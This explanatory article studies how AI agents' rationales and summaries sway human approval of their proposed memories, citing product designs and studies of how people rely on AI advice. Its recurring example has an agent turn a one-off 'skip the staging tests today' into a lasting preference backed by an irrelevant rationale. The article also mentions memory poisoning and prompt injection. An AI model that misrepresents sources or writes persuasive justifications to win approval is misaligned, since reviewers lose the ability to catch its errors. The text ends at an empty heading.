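# How an AI agent's own rationales and summaries affect human approval of its memories

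## What a person sees when an agent asks to remember something

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and sending messages. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers add persistent memory, which is text that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. A coding agent might store the name of a project's logging library, and an email assistant might store that its user never answers sales messages.

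Some products ask a person to review a proposed memory before the agent stores it. The reviewer can approve, edit or reject the entry, which is usually the agent's paraphrase of something a user wrote or a file contains. The agent often adds a rationale, a sentence or two on why the entry is true or worth keeping. The reviewer then judges the original content through two texts that the agent wrote. Most of what researchers know about such judgments comes from related experiments, in which people weigh AI advice, read AI summaries or approve an agent's actions.

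Suppose a developer is releasing a new version of a web service. The team normally runs automated tests on each version in staging, a copy of the live system, to catch faults before release. This time the developer types, "skip the staging tests today, we're late", and the agent skips them. It then proposes to remember "User prefers to skip staging tests", with the reason "This will speed up future deployments".

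The developer's message is the source passage, the original text the entry is based on. It contains two limits, "today" and "we're late", and the entry omits both. That makes it a wrong entry, one that should not go into memory as worded, given the source and what the user meant. The rationale that skipping tests saves time is probably true, but it has no bearing on whether the preference exists, because skipping them would save just as much time if the developer loved the tests. A correct entry might read "User skipped the staging tests once because a release was late", though even that may not be worth keeping.

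### One approval, many sessions

A person who approves a memory doesn't know when it will take effect, as they would with a single shell command. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how GitHub's coding assistant fetches the most recent memories for a repository (the project's shared store of code) at the start of a session and adds them to the model's prompt. Several agents share these memories. In one of the company's examples, the agent that reviews code learns a naming rule for log files. The coding agent later applies the rule to a new service, and the command-line agent uses it to find the right log for a developer who is debugging, all without a person reviewing the memory again.

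GitHub makes repository-level facts available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory in that repository, while user-level preferences apply to one person across repositories. Those preferences may be "stated or inferred" (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). The staging entry would be a preference, so it could appear in projects whose staging tests the developer had never mentioned.

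Copilot deletes memory entries that go unused for 28 days, but the 28 days may restart whenever it validates and uses one. It validates a fact by checking the cited code on the current branch. A preference has no code to check, so Copilot relies on what GitHub calls its "best judgment". A wrong preference could therefore stay in memory for a long time if it keeps seeming relevant.

A bad entry is hard to remove once it has been saved. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested seven clean-up procedures on a memory store poisoned with 30 hostile entries. The score combined how much poison a procedure removed, how much useful memory survived and how well the procedure kept the poison from returning. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. The best procedure, which deleted entries from untrusted sources, scored 0.64. When an instruction was inside an otherwise legitimate entry from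 a trusted source, every non-destructive automatic method failed to remove it. A hasty paraphrase is milder than these planted attacks, but a false clause in a mostly true entry is also awkward to remove because the rest of the entry is legitimate.

### From event to entry

An agent first picks something out of the session to propose as a memory. *How we built Memory Review* (2025), by the coding assistant company Augment Code, lists typical triggers such as a long-term goal that comes up in chat, a decision during debugging, or a relevant piece of code. Agents do not pick well by default. *How we built Agent Builder’s memory system* (Chase, 2026) reports that some agents failed to remember when they should have, while others remembered when they should not have. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, had one person working full time on the prompts for memory.

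Next, the agent words the entry. In Chase's worked example, a user who has received meeting notes in paragraphs writes "Use bullet points instead", and the agent stores "User prefers bullet points for summaries, not paragraphs." This turns one correction into a standing preference, which is harmless here and most likely right. The staging entry also turns a single request into "User prefers", but it is wrong. A reviewer can't tell which entry is wrong from the wording alone, and needs the source passage or a good memory of the conversation.

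The rationale comes last, if the system has a place for one. In some systems it serves more as a record for auditors than as an argument to a reviewer. In *SelfMem*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that attaches a target, the content, a rationale and metadata to every change in its memory. No human approves these changes. The agent reviews its own entries for missing support, stale facts and contradictions, and can consult the raw transcript, which the system keeps in a read-only database.

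### The Copilot record, field by field

GitHub published one example of a memory in full. While reviewing a pull request (a set of proposed code changes), Copilot finds three files that contain the version number of the same API, the interface through which other programs call a service. An experienced developer has updated all three together. Copilot then stores a record with four fields.

| Field | Content in the example | What a reviewer can do with it |
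|---|---|---|
| Subject | "API version synchronization" | Use it as a label; it makes no claim |
| Fact | "API version must match between client SDK, server routes, and documentation." | Compare it with the cited lines |
| Citations | One line each in a client file, a server file and a documentation page | Open the lines and read them |
| Reason | Mismatched versions can break the integration or cause subtle bugs; remembering the places will help keep them aligned | Weigh it as an argument; no cited line settles it |

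Anyone can open the three cited lines and find version 2.1.4 in each. The lines show only that the numbers match, while the fact in the memory is that they must match. Copilot inferred that requirement from one developer's decision to change all three at once. The inference is sensible, and a reviewer who knows the project can confirm it, but not from the cited lines alone.

The reason gives the person even less to check. Its first half is true of almost any software that keeps a version number in several places, and its second half only predicts that the memory will be useful. The same two sentences would sound just as plausible if Copilot had misread one of the files. The same is true of the line about faster deployments, which explains why the entry is valuable but assumes that it is true.

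GitHub's main safeguard relies on the citations. GitHub prompts the agent to check the cited lines before applying a memory and encourages it to store a corrected version if the code contradicts the entry. To test this, GitHub planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradiction and corrected the entry in all the test cases. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it had none. This is good evidence that memory helps developers, but it doesn't show whether a person can spot a wrong entry before it is stored.

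In that January 2026 design, agents stored such records without instruction from the user. Copilot can now also ask for permission first. GitHub's developer documentation lists the subject, the fact and the citations as the key fields of such a request. The list omits the reason, although requests to run a shell command, write a file or open a web address all have a field for the agent's intention. The user can approve or deny the request, but the documented outcomes don't include editing it. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, an update from May 2026, the prompt now also shows whether an entry will be a private preference or a fact that all contributors can see.

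The citation would be the most useful field for the staging entry, because GitHub notes that citations for preferences may quote the user directly. A reviewer who sees "skip the staging tests today, we're late" beside "User prefers to skip staging tests" can see the mismatch. But the prompt does not always appear. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* lists a "don't ask again in this repo" option for memory updates, and a user who chooses it approves entries the agent has not yet written. Memory has been on by default for individual subscribers since March 2026, though they can turn it off, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

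### What other approval screens show

Munirathinam's memorywire is a proposed common format for messages between agents and memory stores, with an optional step for human approval. A review request contains the operation (remember, forget or merge), the agent's identifier, the original request, a diff against current memory, and the agent's reasoning, if it supplies any. The "original request" is the agent's own call to store the text, not what the user typed.

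The diff marks what the new entry would change in memory, much as programmers compare two versions of a file. If memory already holds "Always run staging tests before a release", the diff can show that the new entry conflicts with it. Munirathinam's reference screen then lets the reviewer merge the two entries or delete the older one if the new one replaces it. If memory holds nothing on the subject, the diff is a single new line and doesn't include the user's words.

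While an entry waits for a decision, memorywire hides it from the agent's searches, so the entry has no effect. However, a developer has to turn approval on, and an optional feature automatically approves entries after a run of consistent decisions.

Augment Code added memory approval in response to a complaint about clutter. Its agents had been saving memories that users saw only if they opened the raw memory file, and low-quality entries piled up. In the design the company described in September 2025, the summary of the agent's turn includes a notice such as "1 Pending Memory". Clicking it opens a review screen inside the chat, where the user can approve, edit or discard the draft. The company doesn't mention a rationale from the agent on that screen. This design has two advantages for the staging case. The user is still in the conversation that contains the source passage, and they can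 correct a wrong entry, which a plain approve-or-deny prompt wouldn't allow.

LangChain went furthest in requiring approval. As of January 2026, its Agent Builder, which lets people assemble agents without programming, required a person to approve every memory edit by default. Chase wanted this mainly for security, to limit prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Users who worry less about this can turn approval off, which the company calls "yolo mode". A reviewer checking for an attacker's instructions will probably look for lines that seem out of place, and so may miss one like "User prefers to skip staging tests", which looks like the other lines in the file.

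Some review screens show the agent's reason. ByteRover, a memory tool for coding agents, shows it under the heading "Why", next to summaries of the content before and after the change. In AuditAgent, Nethermind's tool for auditing smart contracts, each card shows a rationale with the proposed content, or with a before-and-after comparison when the change replaces an older item. Reviewers can accept or reject the change in both tools. ByteRover's "before" and "after" are summaries of the stored text, so a reviewer reading them is one step further from the original event than someone reading the text itself.

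### Memory without approval

Agents save many memories without showing them to a reviewer. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had donated their chat histories up to February 2026. By their count, the user had given no command to remember anything in 95.36% of cases.

Zaman and Hoque counted an update as commanded if the user's message just before it contained a phrase such as "remember this" or "save to memory", in English, Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu, with some tolerance for misspellings. They would have counted an update as automatic if the user asked for it in other words, or in Hausa, so the true share of commanded updates may be somewhat higher. A user who gave no command may still have noticed the update, and may not have objected to it. ChatGPT sometimes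 displayed a "memory updated" notice, although it did not appear every time in the researchers' own trials.

The staging mistake also appeared in some of the automatic entries, where the stakes were higher. These entries recorded questions about a passing symptom as lasting traits, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough" (the researchers replaced identifying details in this example).

That study covers ChatGPT's older saved memories. In *Dreaming* (June 2026), OpenAI describes them as dependent on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. That description fits poorly with the 95% figure. *Dreaming* also introduces their successor, a background process that builds memory from many conversations without explicit requests. Users can read a summary of the result and correct or dismiss details in it. Zaman and Hoque note that by September 2026 this summary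 had replaced the list of individual entries as the default view. With this default, the developer would see the staging preference, if at all, as a phrase in a summary, possibly after other conversations had already used it.

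## Measuring whether approval is more accurate or only more frequent

If the developer approves more proposed memories once the agent starts giving reasons, the reasons may have helped the developer recognise good entries, or they may have made every entry look better, including the one about staging tests. The number of approvals could be the same in both cases, but the memory would contain more errors in the second case.

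Telling whether approval is more accurate or only more frequent requires counting how many correct entries and how many wrong entries the reviewer approves and rejects. The correct-approval rate is the share of correct entries the reviewer approves, and the wrong-approval rate is the share of wrong entries the reviewer approves.

An edit counts as a rejection of the original wording. If a reviewer changes "User prefers to skip staging tests" to "User skipped the staging tests once", the edit counts as rejecting a wrong entry, and the new wording then needs its own check.

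### What counts as a wrong entry

A false entry contradicts its source, like a memory that names the wrong logging library. An entry is too broad if it drops a limit that the source contains, as the staging preference does. An out-of-date entry was once true, like a version number that a colleague has changed since the agent read the file. Other entries are true but unwanted. An email assistant may learn from a message that its user is looking for another job and record this, although the user would never want it in memory.

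Reviewers need different evidence for each kind of bad entry. They can catch a false entry, and usually one that is too broad, by reading the source passage. An out-of-date entry still matches its source, so they have to check the current file. Only the user can say whether an entry is unwanted. A study should therefore report the wrong-approval rate separately for each kind. An entry that is true at review but later goes out of date is a maintenance problem and shouldn't count against the reviewer.

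Some entries can't be labeled simply "correct" or "wrong". Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the usual measures assume a known right answer, while text from a language model is often partly right or has no agreed standard. Splitting an entry into single claims before review helps when the entry is only partly right. For open-ended uses, they suggest looking at outcomes, such as whether the user reached their goal, if necessary days or weeks later. Outcomes could reveal unwanted memories that nobody noticed at review, but they also depend on luck. For example, the staging preference is wrong even if it does no harm because the next release happens to contain no faults.

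### Discrimination and approval bias

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say yes. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who check AI output. The theory assumes that some memory entries seem more likely to be correct to the reviewer than others. Correct entries seem more likely to be correct on average, but some incorrect entries seem more likely to be correct than some correct ones. The reviewer approves every entry that seems likely enough to pass a threshold.

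Two numbers describe the result:

d′ = z(correct-approval rate) − z(wrong-approval rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct-approval rate) + z(wrong-approval rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, with p percent of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong entries make, and it is zero for a reviewer who can't tell them apart. Approval bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A more negative c means the reviewer is more ready to approve.

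Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, meaning they tell old faces from new ones about equally well, but the second is more willing to say "old". With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, which makes the first person's memory seem better.

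If a rationale makes correct and wrong entries more convincing by the same amount, approval rates change exactly as if the reviewer had lowered the threshold, so a negative approval bias doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless. The formulas also assume that impressions of correct and wrong entries vary equally widely. When they don't, changing the threshold alone can slightly alter d′, so Wixted recommends a wider analysis, which can draw on people's confidence ratings.

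### A hundred proposed memories

In this example, an agent proposes 100 memories, 80 correct and 20 wrong. The approval rates below are invented. Fractional counts are averages over many such batches. Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions, both approvals and rejections, that are right.

| What the reviewer sees | Correct entries approved | Wrong entries approved | Overall accuracy | Wrong share of stored entries | d′ | c |
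|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry alone | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% | 10.5% | 1.29 | −0.39 |
| Entry and rationale | 74.4 of 80 (93%) | 11.4 of 20 (57%) | 83% | 13.3% | 1.30 | −0.83 |
| Entry and source passage | 70.4 of 80 (88%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 86.4% | 5.4% | 2.02 | −0.17 |

The rationale makes the reviewer more willing to approve entries but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Overall accuracy rises by three percentage points because correct entries outnumber wrong ones by four to one. For every 100 entries, the reviewer makes 6.4 more correct approvals and 3.4 fewer correct rejections. The share of stored entries that are wrong also grows by about a quarter.

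If half of the entries were wrong, the rationale would lower the same reviewer's accuracy from 72.5% to 68%. At these approval rates, the rationale raises accuracy only when more than 68% of the entries are correct. In the original batch, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would score 80%, the same as the reviewer who judged each entry without the rationale.

The source passage helps reviewers tell accurate memories from inaccurate ones. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, people can monitor an AI system only if they can detect the relevant cues, and a badly designed interface can prevent this. In the staging case, those cues are "today" and "we're late", which appear only in the source passage.

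### Why approvals, trust and accuracy can mislead

A product's logs can show how often users approve, but approvals can rise without any gain in discrimination, as they do in the example, from 76 to almost 86. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on an AI's predictions more when they also saw explanations. Much of the increase seems to have come from trials on which the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. Agreement figures alone would have made the explanations look like a success, though this analysis was exploratory and needs follow-up.

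Trust ratings measure an attitude, which may not match what people do. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) valued explanations of the AI's recommendations, and four explicitly linked explanations to more trust and more willingness to act on the advice. Yet explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted recommendations. Eye tracking showed that participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge.

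In real data too, accuracy can change little while the types of error shift. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models on judging answers to questions about images, with and without a supporting explanation. Plausible explanations lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45, about as much as in the invented example, with no clear change in d′. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, while the share of wrong answers that the models rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Gemma 3-27B became more accurate overall even though it rejected fewer wrong answers. Because the judges were AI models, these results illustrate the arithmetic better than they predict how a human reviewer would behave.

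In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in word puzzles. Compared with people who had no AI help, those who saw an AI recommendation had a c 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation had a c 0.34 lower. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. However, a lower c here means a greater readiness to say that a theme is present, which was not always what the AI recommended. Approving a memory, by contrast, always means agreeing with the agent. Each person also judged only 20 puzzles, half of them in training, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in d′.

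### When one error costs more than the other

Overall accuracy treats storing a wrong entry and rejecting a correct one as equally bad. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, instead weight each of the four outcomes by its probability and by its benefit or cost. The best threshold is the one with the highest total. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives a formula for it, which for memory approval becomes:

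best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(wrong entries ÷ correct entries) × (cost of storing a wrong entry ÷ cost of rejecting a correct one)]

For the reviewer with a d′ of 1.29, the best approval bias is about −1.07 if storing a wrong entry and rejecting a correct one are equally harmful. The rationale improves accuracy because it makes the reviewer more willing to approve, though still less willing than this best value. If storing a wrong entry is four times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the best bias is zero. At ten times, it is about 0.71, and the reviewer should approve only 9% of wrong entries but, because of poor discrimination, also only 47% of correct ones.

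The rationale starts to do more harm than good much earlier than that. In the 100-entry example, this happens once storing a wrong entry is about 1.9 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. The ratio for memory entries is probably often higher, because a wrong entry can affect many later sessions and is hard to remove, whereas a user can usually repeat a preference they rejected by mistake. The ratio also varies between entries. Wrongly storing a preference for bullet points does far less harm than wrongly storing a preference for skipping tests, so no single threshold suits both.

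Reviewers may struggle to find the right balance between approving and rejecting memories. Landy describes airport baggage screeners, who have reason to let bags through because weapons are rare, but also reason to stop them because missing a weapon could cause a disaster. A memory reviewer is in a similar position if most entries are correct and the few wrong ones are harmful. Landy cites evidence that people set their thresholds badly when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

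### What measures of appropriate reliance add

In research on AI advice, appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it. Some counted overreliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. In memory review, the corresponding measures are the wrong-approval rate and the share of correct entries that the reviewer rejects.

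Other studies recorded a person's decision before showing the advice, to find out what the advice changed. A memory study could similarly ask reviewers to decide on each entry before they see the rationale. Relative AI reliance would then be the share of initially rejected correct entries that reviewers approved after reading the rationale. Relative self-reliance would be the share of initially rejected wrong entries that they still rejected afterwards.

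Suppose that the rationale in the 100-entry example only turns rejections into approvals. The reviewer initially rejects 12 correct entries and, after reading the rationale, approves 6.4 of them, for a relative AI reliance of 53%. They also initially reject 12 wrong entries and still reject 8.6 of them afterward, for a relative self-reliance of 72%. The rationale therefore leads the reviewer to correct 53% of their mistaken rejections, but also to reverse 28% of their sound ones.

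Both figures leave out the eight wrong entries that the reviewer approved from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first decision already agrees with the AI. Those eight entries still go into memory, so a study also needs the wrong-approval rate.

Asking for a first decision may also change how people respond to advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and about 20% if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, so people mostly kept their own answer. A reviewer who has formed no view before reading the agent's case may be much easier to persuade.

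### How many wrong entries a study needs

An experiment on rationales has to include enough wrong entries, because correct ones contribute nothing to the wrong-approval rate. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 57%, using the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.57 × 0.43) ÷ (0.57 − 0.40)² ≈ 132

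Each condition would need 132 wrong entries, or 660 entries in total if one in five is wrong. Researchers could save time by planting a higher proportion of wrong entries, but reviewers who notice frequent errors may become more cautious than they would be at work.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer judges ten wrong entries in a single condition, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the required number of wrong entries grows by a factor of 1.9, to about 251. Having the same people work with and without rationales can reduce this number, because each person's general readiness to approve then affects both conditions.

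Showing that discrimination stayed the same is harder still. With 660 independent decisions per condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference in d′ would be about ±0.37, so a moderate improvement or decline could go unnoticed. Individual reviewers' scores are even less certain. A reviewer who sees four wrong entries and approves none has a wrong-approval rate of zero, for which z is undefined. Wixted describes a common correction that replaces zero approvals with half an approval, giving a rate of 12.5% here, but d′ then depends heavily on the correction.

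Researchers can avoid the effect of the approval threshold by showing people a correct and an incorrect wording of the same event and asking which is right. Wixted notes that even the percentage of correct answers is then a fair measure of discrimination. The test would show whether a rationale helps people tell the correct wording from the wrong one, but not how many wrong entries they would approve on a real screen, where they see one wording at a time.

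## How a written rationale changes the reviewer's decision

In the hypothetical batch of 100 proposed memories, the rationale made the reviewer more likely to approve both correct and wrong entries. In several experiments, people responded to AI explanations in roughly this way, although the effect varies a lot with the task and the person. None of these experiments involved agent memory, so their results should be applied to it with some care.

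### Early doubts about explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice faulty reasoning in AI advice and overrule it, as designers hope. It used tasks where a person working with an AI had a fair chance of beating the AI alone. The explanations made people accept both right and wrong advice more often, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) summarizes the study as finding that the explanations raised trust to an inappropriate degree. The explanations were simple texts or displays that people could read but not question, much like the rationale on a memory prompt.

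A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information, for example "I suggest storing this because it seems worth remembering". Eiband, Buschek and colleagues studied such explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), and Mishra and colleagues cite their work as evidence that empty reasons can raise trust. This suggests that part of a rationale's effect may come from its presence rather than its content, though higher trust doesn't prove that people would accept more wrong advice.

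### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for social ventures, and screeners reject the weaker proposals before the main judging. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how AI advice changes this screening. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 pass-or-reject decisions on 48 real proposals from a 2024 competition on health equity. The rubric included both objective criteria, which depend on facts, and subjective ones, which depend on personal judgment.

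The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or seeing the same recommendation with a written rationale. Comparing the last two is useful for memory, because a proposed entry is already a recommendation to store something, and the rationale is added to it.

The newest of the paper's several versions is the subject of a November 2026 talk, for which TECHNIS, an innovation research group, has published an abstract. The researchers compare the evaluators' decisions with the verdicts of independent experts. Evaluators followed recommendations more often when they came with a rationale, but only recommendations without one improved their decisions. They were especially ready to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection, which led them to turn down substantially more good proposals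 (false negatives). According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the paper by the consultancy Okoone, they also let through fewer weak proposals (false positives).

The closest match in this experiment for a wrong approval is a false negative, in which an evaluator rejects a good proposal on GPT-4's recommendation. The evaluator has accepted wrong advice, as a developer does by approving the staging entry, even though many people would read "false negative" as excessive caution.

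The 2025 conference version reports a more favorable result for the rationale, with evaluators who had either kind of AI help doing better than those working alone. But evaluators who saw a rationale still agreed more with GPT-4 than those who saw only its recommendation, and their decisions were no better. This finding is consistent across versions.

Most of GPT-4's influence on evaluators seems to have come from the recommendation itself. By Okoone's figures, evaluators agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time when they worked alone and about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without a rationale. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early version of the paper, evaluators followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often with a rationale when the decision involved subjective criteria. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or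 rejecting it on objective criteria. Field experts were influenced in the same way as community screeners.

A rationale can also be wrong when the verdict is right. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* looks at proposals that both the organisation's AI tool and its human screeners had rejected. For 53% of them, the screeners thought at least one of the AI's reasons was incorrect. A reviewer who finds an error in an agent's rationale may therefore have learned very little about the entry itself.

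### When the advice has a firmer answer

Whether a health venture deserves further consideration is partly subjective. Three other experiments used questions with more objective answers, which makes it easier to tell whether people agreed with right or wrong advice.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the rest also read an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive tone.

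The neutral explanation produced the clearest increase in reliance on the AI compared with the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise as the tone became more persuasive. The increase with the somewhat persuasive explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, and the effect tapered off with the extreme one, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which gave them some chance to learn when to doubt the AI. But in the researchers' exploratory analysis, much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions.

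Mishra and colleagues got a somewhat better result for explanations. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, and half of the participants also read a short explanation. They chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, according to three independent automotive experts.

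With explanations, participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and wrong advice 62.3% of the time, up from 60.0%. The increase for wrong advice was not significant, and the two increases did not differ detectably. Calculated from these pooled rates, c moves from about −0.39 to −0.49, which means participants became a little readier to agree. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, rises from about 0.27 to 0.35, but any gain was too small for the experiment to confirm.

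Their decisions did become more accurate, by about three percentage points, as one would expect when people follow a mostly reliable adviser more often. For every 100 decisions, the explanations led people to accept right advice about 3.5 more times and wrong advice about 0.6 more times. On those figures, explanations would be worth having unless accepting wrong advice did more than about six times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

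That ratio is very uncertain, however. Only about 480 decisions in each group concerned wrong advice, so the increase in acceptance of wrong advice has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, even if every decision is treated as independent. If the true increase were 8.5 points, the upper end of that range, explanations would stop being worthwhile at a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio for a harmful memory could easily be higher.

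Both of these experiments showed the advice from the start. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people answer first, to see who changed their answer after getting advice. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI suggestion that was right 73% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation. Others saw the most important data highlighted, in a bar chart or in a text description, with the same information in each format.

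When the AI contradicted their first answer, people switched to its suggestion 43% of the time. Text explanations had the strongest effect. They multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 (plausible range 2 to almost 22) for people with no experience of AI. The same model implies a factor of about 1.8 for people with experience.

| Participants and what they saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
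|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues: no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Mishra and colleagues: explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| Spillner and colleagues: text, people with AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Spillner and colleagues: text, people without AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |

The rates from Spillner and colleagues cover only cases in which the AI contradicted the person, so they can't be compared directly with the rates for used cars. The last row is the most worrying, because people new to AI gave up a correct answer for a wrong one almost as readily as they corrected a mistake. But the researchers compared these subgroups by eye after their original study plan failed, and a new experiment might find a smaller difference between the subgroups.

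Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations that told readers to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. All of them had already given the right answer, and the AI had agreed with them. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first one. A reviewer who thinks a memory looks fine will probably skim the rationale or skip it. The rationale will then have most of its influence when the reviewer has doubts, which are what keep wrong entries out.

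### Why a reason makes people readier to agree

The simplest explanation suggested for a rationale's influence is its fluency. Language models write smooth, confident prose whether or not the judgment behind it is sound, and readers may take good writing as a sign of good reasoning. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the newest MIT Solve paper, which describes such rationales as optimised for "linguistic fluency and persuasiveness". The experiment with different tones supports this only in part, because even its neutral explanations were fluent and it didn't test clumsy ones. It does suggest that ordinary, competent prose is enough to influence reviewers and that a persuasive tone adds nothing. The agent's sentence about faster deployments is written in this ordinary style.

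There is better evidence that people treat coherence as proof. In the 2025 version of the MIT Solve study, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 more when its rationale was persuasive and its verdicts on the criteria were consistent with each other. This is a correlation, and proposals that were stronger candidates for rejection may have been easier to argue against consistently. The used-car experiment avoids that problem. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the overall advice along with two assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. They arranged the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

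Agreement between the assessments therefore did not show whether the advice was right, but people acted as if it did. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share a mistake. An entry and its rationale can too, because the same agent writes both. If the agent has misread "skip the staging tests today" as a lasting preference, it will write a rationale that agrees with the mistaken entry.

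A third possible cause is that an explanation saves people the effort of checking an answer, because it can feel like a check that somebody has already done. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading comprehension experiment in which people could verify an AI's answer by doing the task themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer without using either. The newest MIT Solve paper also concludes that rationales led evaluators to correct fewer AI errors, because persuasive text replaced independent verification.

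In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, explanations also drew attention away from the shift plan, but they did not significantly change acceptance or participants' confidence in their decisions. Less checking may therefore contribute to agreement without always producing it. When a memory prompt has no source passage, the reviewer has even less to look at besides the agent's own words.

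Lane and colleagues tracked evaluators' mouse activity in the MIT Solve experiment. The early version of their paper reports that evaluators who clicked more while considering a rejection on objective grounds overruled GPT-4 more often, especially when they had a rationale. Looking more closely may have uncovered errors, or these evaluators may have already been doubtful and clicked around for grounds to disagree. The data can't tell us which, but they fit the idea that the danger lies in reading a rationale instead of the evidence.

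Finally, a system that gives reasons may seem more competent. The MIT Solve researchers describe an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a decision because they have read a convincing account of it. The work on placebic explanations is the most direct evidence for this cause, because an empty reason can make a system look thoughtful but gives the reader nothing to evaluate. The difference between newcomers and experienced users in the study by Spillner and colleagues is also consistent with it. People who have seen an AI give a good reason for a bad answer may be less impressed by the next reason it gives. However, the experienced users were also more sceptical of correct advice.

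These causes would affect memory approval differently. If coherence is the main problem, adding a rationale from the same agent will make reviewers' decisions worse, however carefully the agent writes it. If saved effort is the problem, the effect depends largely on whether the original message is quicker to read than the rationale. "Skip the staging tests today, we're late" is shorter than many rationales, and a reviewer can decide from it.

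### From advice to memory approval

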